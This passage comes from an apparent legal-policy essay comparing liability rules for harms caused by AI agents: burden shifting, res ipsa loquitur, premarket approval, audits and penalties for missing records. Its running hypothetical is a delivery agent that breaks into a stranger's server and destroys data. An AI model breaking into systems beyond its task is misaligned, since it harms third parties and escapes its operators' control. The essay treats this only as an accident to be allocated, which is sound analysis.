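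Supporters of safe harbours argue that developers need clear duties, set out in a standard they can read before releasing an agent, because a jury decides what counts as reasonable care only after the harm. A safe harbour also gives developers a reason to seek audits. Ramakrishnan expects liability to make developers reluctant to investigate risks, and this incentive could offset that reluctance. Auditors may also find dangers before anyone is hurt.

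The value of an audit depends on how many careless developers fail it. Take the earlier example of 1,000 AI systems, 200 of them released carelessly, in which careless releases cause break-ins 10 percent of the time and careful ones 1 percent. After a break-in, the chance of carelessness was 71 percent. If 95 percent of the careful systems pass an audit, the chance for a certified system is:

| Careless systems that pass | Certified systems that are careless | Chance of carelessness after a break-in |
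|---|---|---|
| 80% | 17% | 68% |
| 40% | 10% | 51% |
| 10% | 3% | 21% |

Even if an audit catches 60 percent of careless systems, a system that passes it and is later broken into is about as likely to be careless as not. The evidence supports a presumption of care only in the last row of the table, and a legislature cannot know which row applies until auditors have a track record. An auditor that developers choose and pay also has a reason not to fail many of them.

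The more serious objection is that claimants may be unable to use their right to rebut the presumption. *Computer says guilty* (Green, 2023) argues that a presumption causes miscarriages of justice if it is unrealistic or if nobody can rebut it in practice. The server's owner would need to see the audit report and the agent's release history to tell whether an auditor tested for break-ins, or whether the developer changed the agent after the audit.

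A legislature could grant the safe-harbour presumption only to a developer that gives the claimant the audit report, the test results behind it and the logs of the incident, under a protective order if necessary. The presumption would cover only the risks and the version that the auditor had examined, and it would end if the developer had hidden a known problem from the auditor. A developer that kept those records private could still defend itself under the ordinary rules and offer its compliance as evidence of care.

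## Comparing the rules by errors, costs and incentives

Res ipsa loquitur, premarket approval, and a disparate-impact rule adapted to accidents would treat the destroyed server data differently. Under the adapted disparate-impact rule, the server's owner must first prove that the agent breaks into computers abnormally often. The developer must then show that further precautions would have cost more than the harm they would have prevented.

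### One break-in under three rules

| | Res ipsa loquitur | Adapted disparate impact | Premarket approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| What starts the process | One break-in and a lawsuit | A lawsuit backed by a record of break-ins | The developer's application to sell the agent |
| Who must prove what | Owner: such break-ins usually come from careless developers | Owner: an abnormal break-in rate. Developer: further precautions were not worth their cost | Developer: the agent is safe enough |
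| When | After the harm | After enough harm to measure a rate | Before release |
| Who loses if the evidence does not exist | Owner, unless the jury accepts the inference | Owner if nobody counted break-ins; developer if nobody costed the precautions | Developer, which may not sell the agent |

Only res ipsa loquitur lets the owner rely on a single break-in. Under the adapted rule, the first victim would almost certainly lose, because one break-in does not establish a rate. The twentieth victim might win, but would have to find the other nineteen and learn how many tasks the agent had performed. Premarket approval might have kept the agent off the market, but it does not provide damages to victims.

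If the developer ran no tests, it has little evidence to rebut an inference of carelessness, but the jury may still find in its favour. Under the adapted rule, the same developer loses once the owner proves the rate, because it cannot show what further precautions would have cost or prevented. A regulator would refuse to approve the agent until the developer ran the tests.

A legislature could combine the rules. A regulator's file would contain pre-release test results, and a condition of approval could require the developer to count tasks and report break-ins. The owner could use the test results to support an inference of carelessness, and the task counts and reports to prove an abnormal rate of break-ins. In either kind of lawsuit, the owner would still have to prove that more care would have saved the data.

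### Wrong outcomes in 100 accidents

Shifting the burden of persuasion on breach helps the victims of careless developers, but some careful developers will lose too. Which effect is larger depends on how many of the developers were careless. Take 100 break-ins like this one, each involving a different developer and a $400,000 loss. Nobody has measured how such cases turn out, so these inputs are assumptions:

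- Under the ordinary rule, claimants without access to the developer's records fail in 90 percent of the cases they deserve to win.
- Under the ordinary rule, no careful developer loses.
- If developers must prove that they took care, 5 percent of careless ones succeed anyway.
- If developers must prove that they took care, 20 percent of careful ones fail.

If c of the 100 developers were careless, the number of wrong outcomes is

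ordinary rule: 0.9 × c

shifted burden: 0.05 × c + 0.2 × (100 − c)

| Careless developers among the 100 | Errors under the ordinary rule | Errors under the shifted burden |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.5 | 19.25 |
| 19 | 17.1 | 17.15 |
| 60 | 54 | 11 |

With 60 careless developers, the ordinary rule leaves 54 owners with $21.6 million in losses that they should have recovered. Shifting the burden reduces the number of such owners to three, but eight careful developers wrongly pay a total of $3.2 million. With five careless developers, the shifted burden produces about four times as many errors as the ordinary rule. The two rules produce the same number of errors when about 19 percent of developers are careless.

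That percentage is the share of accidents that involve a careless developer, which can be much higher than the share of developers who are careless. If careless releases cause break-ins ten times as often as careful ones, they account for 19 percent of break-ins when only about 2 percent of releases are careless. If both cause break-ins equally often, 19 percent of releases must be careless to reach the same share. The case for shifting the burden is therefore much stronger for failures that careful developers rarely have.

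The crossing point also depends on the other assumptions. It would rise to about 31 percent if discovery worked well enough that claimants lost only half of their good cases. It would rise to about 48 percent if nobody could explain the break-ins and 80 percent of careful developers therefore failed to clear themselves.

Res ipsa loquitur is harder to compare with the other rules because its results depend on whether juries infer carelessness. If every developer stayed silent and every jury inferred carelessness, all 100 owners would win. That would produce 40 errors if 60 developers were careless, and 95 if five were. Careful developers would presumably produce their records, so there should be fewer errors. But an owner would still lose whenever those records left the jury evenly divided.

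### When one error is worse than the other

These totals give equal weight to leaving a victim uncompensated and wrongly holding a developer liable, as courts usually do. *Burden of Proof* (Kaplow, 2012) quotes Justice Harlan's opinion in a 1970 Supreme Court case that a mistaken verdict for the defendant in a suit for money is "no more serious in general" than one for the claimant. Kaplow considers this too weak a reason for the more-likely-than-not standard. A doctor would not operate just because an illness was 51 percent likely, without weighing the operation's possible benefits and harms.

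Giving the two errors different weights changes the result considerably:

| Weight of wrongly charging a careful developer, compared with leaving a victim unpaid | Share of careless developers above which shifting does better |
|---|---|
| Half as much | 11% |
| The same | 19% |
| Twice as much | 32% |
| Five times as much | 54% |

For a loss of $400,000, there is little reason to give a large developer's money more weight than the owner's. The developer can absorb a judgment as a business expense, whereas the loss might close the owner's company. A start-up with one product is less able to absorb a judgment, and society also loses if mistaken judgments drive useful products from the market.

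### What the evidence costs

Hay and Spier's theory leaves errors aside and compares what the evidence costs. In their model, the party with the burden presents evidence only when it is favourable, and the other party presents nothing. Suppose it costs an owner $300,000 to prove carelessness and a developer $30,000 to prove care. With 60 careless developers among the 100, the bill is

owners have the burden: 60 × $300,000 = $18 million

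developers have the burden: 40 × $30,000 = $1.2 million

With five careless developers, the figures are $1.5 million and $2.85 million. Shifting the burden saves money when more than about 9 percent of the developers are careless. Between 9 and 19 percent, shifting it reduces spending on evidence but, under the assumptions above, produces more wrong outcomes, so a court would have to decide how much accuracy is worth.

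The cost of obtaining evidence may also justify the "exclusive control" test, which Prosser and Ramakrishnan reject. Hay and Spier suggest that this test matters in res ipsa loquitur partly because a defendant who controlled the thing that caused the harm has better access to evidence about it. That is a reason to put the burden on a developer that runs the agent on its own machines, even if its control doesn't show whether it was careful.

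A court could instead appoint a neutral expert to investigate. The court does not know in advance what the evidence will show, so it would have to pay for an investigation in every case. At $60,000 each, 100 investigations would cost $6 million. That costs less than leaving the burden on the owners if more than 20 of the developers were careless, but always more than putting the burden on the developers.

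The model probably overstates the case for relying on developers. Hay and Spier assume that the court sees either all of the evidence or none of it, because an opponent would supply whatever a party left out. The server's owner could not supply what a developer left out. A developer might present the 20 tests that its agent passed and omit the one it failed, so a neutral expert could be worth the extra money.

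Shifting the burden can also attract weak claims. A careful developer that must spend $30,000 to prove its care would rather settle an unjustified claim for $20,000. Requiring claimants to prove a malfunction first would deter many such suits, since the burden would not shift for someone whose server crashed for an unknown reason.

### Conduct before the accident

Hay and Spier show that the burden of proof need not affect how carefully developers work. If both sides can cheaply obtain accurate evidence, a careless developer loses and a careful one wins, no matter who has the burden. Developers will then take the precautions the law requires under either rule, as long as it requires only those worth their cost.

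The result depends on access that the server's owner doesn't have. Under the ordinary rule in the calculation above, a careless developer pays an average of $40,000 per accident and a careful one pays nothing. With the burden shifted, the careless developer pays $380,000 and the careful one $80,000. Once an accident has happened, having been careful therefore saves a developer an average of $300,000, up from $40,000 under the ordinary rule.

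*A Primary Activity Approach to Proof Burdens* (Sanchirico, 2008) concludes instead that when a dispute concerns one party's conduct, that party's incentive is strongest if the other party bears the burden. Shifting the burden to the developer clearly does make care less rewarding in one way, because a careful developer has to pay to prove its care. In the server case, though, a $30,000 bill would reduce the advantage of being careful only from $300,000 to $270,000. Sanchirico's conclusion seems a better guide when the other party can get the evidence.

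The choice is also harder when the parties can distort the evidence. *Rules of Proof, Courts, and Incentives* (2007) finds that the more-likely-than-not standard, together with the common law's rules for excluding evidence, can still lead people to take proper care. But the same rules can also produce bad results, depending on what the parties expect the court to do. A clear rule on who has the burden of proof helps by aligning their expectations.

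Kaplow argues that how strong the evidence must be should depend on how much harmful conduct the standard would deter and how much useful conduct it would discourage, which he calls chilling. Neither effect depends directly on whether the particular defendant is more likely than not to have done wrong. His theory doesn't concern who must present the evidence, but shifting the burden of persuasion to a developer, like lowering the standard of proof, makes it easier to hold the developer liable.

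For example, suppose an agent breaks into ten servers in every million tasks, and a safeguard that costs $1 per task would reduce that to one. Leaving out the safeguard is careless, because it would prevent $3.60 of expected harm per task. Using the same assumptions about courts, the developer's average cost per task, including damages, is:

| | Ordinary rule | Shifted burden |
|---|---|---|
| Without the safeguard | $0.40 | $3.80 |
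| With the safeguard | $1.00 | $1.08 |

The developer saves money by leaving out the safeguard under the ordinary rule, but by installing it under the shifted burden. Courts' mistakes cost the careful developer the extra eight cents per task, and an agent that earns less than that would disappear from the market.

Kaplow's model assumes that the conduct discouraged by mistaken liability is harmless to others. But a carefully built agent that still breaks into a server once in a million tasks causes 40 cents of expected damage per task. Society therefore loses less than the model implies when such an agent leaves the market, unless the agent also brings large benefits to people who do not pay for it, as Ramakrishnan thinks many foundation models do.

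Counting errors can mislead a court because developers respond to the rule. Suppose that shifting the burden persuades the developers behind 50 of the 60 careless accidents to install the safeguard, and those 50 break-ins fall to five. There are now 55 accidents, ten of them careless. The ordinary rule would get nine of these cases wrong and the shifted burden 9.5, so a court that looked only at errors would slightly prefer the ordinary rule. If the court returned to that rule, developers would again save money by leaving out the safeguard, and 45 break-ins costing $18 million would return.

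The calculation is different for premarket approval, because the regulator is deciding whether to allow future conduct. Kaplow compares this decision to choosing a medical treatment, where a drug that helps fewer than half of its patients may deserve approval if the benefit is large and the side effects are mild. Likewise, a regulator should not approve a delivery agent just because it is probably safe, since a 10 percent chance that it would attack hospital networks could easily outweigh the benefit of cheaper deliveries.

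Approval can also reduce chilling by telling developers in advance what they must do. *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation* (Schwartzstein and Shleifer, 2013) argues that unpredictable court decisions discourage firms from entering a market or innovating, and that safety standards can bring some of that activity back. The theory applies where society gains more from an innovation than the innovator does. In those cases, compliance should sometimes end liability and sometimes only reduce the penalty. Ending liability requires considerable trust in the standard, and few AI standards yet justify that trust.

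### Why a developer might choose not to know

A careless developer can reduce its expected damages by taking more care or by making its carelessness harder to prove. *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* (Wagner, 1997) describes how American law encouraged chemical companies to do the latter. Anyone who blamed a product for a cancer had to produce scientific research showing that the product could cause it. The manufacturer was best placed to do that research, but could usually avoid liability by doing none. At the time, no toxicity research was available for more than 80 percent of the chemicals in commerce.

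Wagner calls this "immunity for ignorance" and its counterpart a "penalty for knowledge". A manufacturer that tested its product and found a danger gave claimants the evidence they lacked. Thorough testing did not reliably protect the manufacturer, because only some states gave a complete defence to companies whose research had matched the best available knowledge, and claimants could often choose where to sue.

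Margaret Berger, another legal scholar, made a similar argument the same year. Ramakrishnan quotes her explanation of why a company may rationally decide that "it is not in the corporation's best interest to test and disclose". The problem continued after the 1990s. Wagner (2024), in *When a Corporation’s Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm*, writes that many corporations have delayed or reduced their liability by controlling the research that claimants need to prove causation.

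Ramakrishnan expects the incentive to be stronger for AI. US regulators can order tests of chemicals and require carmakers to recall dangerous cars, which pushes those companies to investigate even when lawsuits discourage it. California and New York require frontier developers to disclose their safety protocols, but Ramakrishnan finds no comparable general regime for AI. Society also depends heavily on developers to discover what their models can do.

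The incentive to avoid learning about harms may be weaker for AI developers than for makers of toxic chemicals. A cancer can appear decades after exposure, so a chemical company can sell a dangerous product for years without learning of the harm. An AI developer has to run its agent to find out whether it works, and people notice a wrecked server quickly. Customers may also refuse to buy an untested agent. These pressures are weakest for rare harms to strangers, such as the server's owner, whose losses neither the developer nor its customers bear.

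Lawsuits can also discourage developers from speaking openly. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Behind the Curtain*, argue that the AI companies that warn most honestly about their products create the most evidence that harm was foreseeable. They predict that company lawyers will push to tone the warnings down. They also say the defence will likely answer that frequent warnings show a company took the danger seriously. A jury might accept this answer if the company acted on its warnings, but a warning followed by a hurried release would help the claimant.

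Replacing negligence with strict liability would not remove these incentives. A record showing that the developer knew of a danger could still lead to punitive damages. Evidence that the agent caused the harm would cost the developer even more, because the claimant would need little else to win. Ramakrishnan adds that, under strict liability, a risky release that leaves no logs could no longer count against the developer as carelessness, as it can under negligence.

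### Making missing records expensive

Ramakrishnan suggests penalties that legislatures could add to ordinary damages. A developer that lost a lawsuit could owe extra if it had not discovered and disclosed the incident, or had not hired independent experts to look for such risks. After a catastrophe, the developer's officers and directors could be personally liable if it had hired no such experts, or if it had skipped a precaution that a comparable developer used and that would plausibly have prevented the disaster.

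Most of these penalties apply only after the claimant has won, which limits their effect. Suppose a careless developer expects an owner without records to win 10 percent of the time, and an owner with full logs and test results to win 80 percent of the time:

| The developer's choice and the rule | Expected cost per break-in |
|---|---|
| Keeps records | $320,000 |
| Keeps none, ordinary damages | $40,000 |
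| Keeps none, double damages if it loses | $80,000 |
| Keeps none, and must prove that it took care | $380,000 |

Doubling the damages hardly changes the decision, because the missing records stop most owners from winning in the first place. The multiplier would have to be eight before keeping records cost no more than keeping none. Shifting the burden works better because it removes the advantage that the developer gets from having no records. (A fine for keeping no logs, payable whether or not anyone sues, would also avoid the problem.)

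Wagner proposes a similar remedy for toxic products. If a manufacturer had not done a minimum set of safety tests, courts would presume that its product caused a claimant's serious illness, as long as the claimant had been exposed to the product and it might have caused the illness. The manufacturer could rebut this by proving that the product was harmless. The ordinary rules would apply to a manufacturer that had done the minimum tests, and one that had tested comprehensively and found its product safe would be immune. Companies would have five to ten years to prepare.

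Some courts have reached a similar result on their own. In *Elam v. Alcolac* (1988), people living near a Missouri chemical plant blamed their illnesses on its releases. The company had failed to do the monitoring that regulators required and had run a faulty incinerator for more than two years, so nobody knew which chemicals had escaped or in what amounts. The appeals court ruled for the residents despite serious gaps in their proof of causation, because the company's conduct had made the usual proof impossible.

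If Wagner's rule applied to the delivery agent, the developer would have to show that it had run a basic test for break-ins. If it had not run one, the court would presume that the test would have prevented the harm, and the owner would not have to guess how the developer's managers would have reacted to a bad result. The developer could still rerun the agent and show that the test would have found nothing.

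Deciding what counts as the minimum is difficult. Wagner would ideally leave that to a panel of scientists. The basic laboratory tests for chemicals change slowly, but a list of tests for AI agents might be out of date within months. Developers might also run the listed tests and avoid looking further, especially if passing them restored the protection of the ordinary rules. The panel would need to revise its list often, and the presumption should return if a developer ignored signs of a danger the list did not cover.

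Immunity for thorough testing is harder to justify for AI. It would reward research more than a presumption of care would, but the owner would recover nothing even if the developer had been careless in some other way, such as giving the agent access to passwords it did not need.

### What a lawsuit brings to light

Companies also lose business when a lawsuit exposes how they behaved. Jacob and Shapira argue in *An Information-Production Theory of Liability Rules* that fault-based claims are especially good at producing this information. To prove negligence, a claimant has to find out how the accident happened, whether the defendant could have avoided it and how competitors handle the same risk. Strict liability requires much less proof, so the public may learn only that the defendant caused harm.

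They start with an episode from the 1990s, when physicians' organisations in several countries lobbied for strict liability in medical malpractice, even though it would have made it easier for patients to win. Insurance usually covered the damages, but no insurer could repair a doctor's reputation after a trial about their competence. Even settled cases can damage a reputation. In 2007 the *Chicago Tribune* used depositions and documents from parents' lawsuits to expose dangerous cribs and car seats.

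Jacob and Shapira apply the argument to new technology using the first fatal crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, in 2016. Early news reports attributed the crash to a blind spot in the system. Seven months later, US regulators found no defect and blamed the driver, who had ignored repeated warnings. An inquiry into fault can therefore clear a developer. Because a regulator carried out this inquiry, the example supports inquiries better than it supports lawsuits, but Jacob and Shapira doubt that regulators will have the resources to investigate every accident.

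Jacob and Shapira accept that the argument is weaker where potential victims cannot choose whom to avoid. The server's owner is in that position, having never chosen the agent. Delivery firms could stop buying the agent, but they may care more about speed and price than about strangers' servers. Secret settlements and protective orders can also keep the evidence from the public. To limit this, Jacob and Shapira suggest releasing basic details of earlier disputes once similar complaints reach a set number, perhaps five.

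Shifting the burden of proof to the developer might reveal less than an ordinary negligence trial in which the claimant can get the records. A careless developer could stay silent and lose. The claimant would be paid, but the public would never see the skipped tests or the warnings managers ignored. The public would learn only that the developer could not or would not prove it had been careful, which is still more than strict liability would reveal.

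Ramakrishnan accepts that the argument has force but would keep his malfunction doctrine because he thinks it is fair to claimants and expects them to investigate anyway. Several complaints against OpenAI over suicides and a killing already allege that the company cut short its safety testing. One also alleges that Microsoft knew this and still approved the model's release through a joint safety board.

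Those complaints show that lawyers will look for wrongdoing when the harm is a death and punitive damages are possible. An owner who has lost $400,000 has much less reason to continue the lawsuit once the developer offers to pay in full. A court could preserve some of the benefit by requiring a developer to file a public summary of its tests and known failures if it relies on the shifted burden's protections, such as a protective order.
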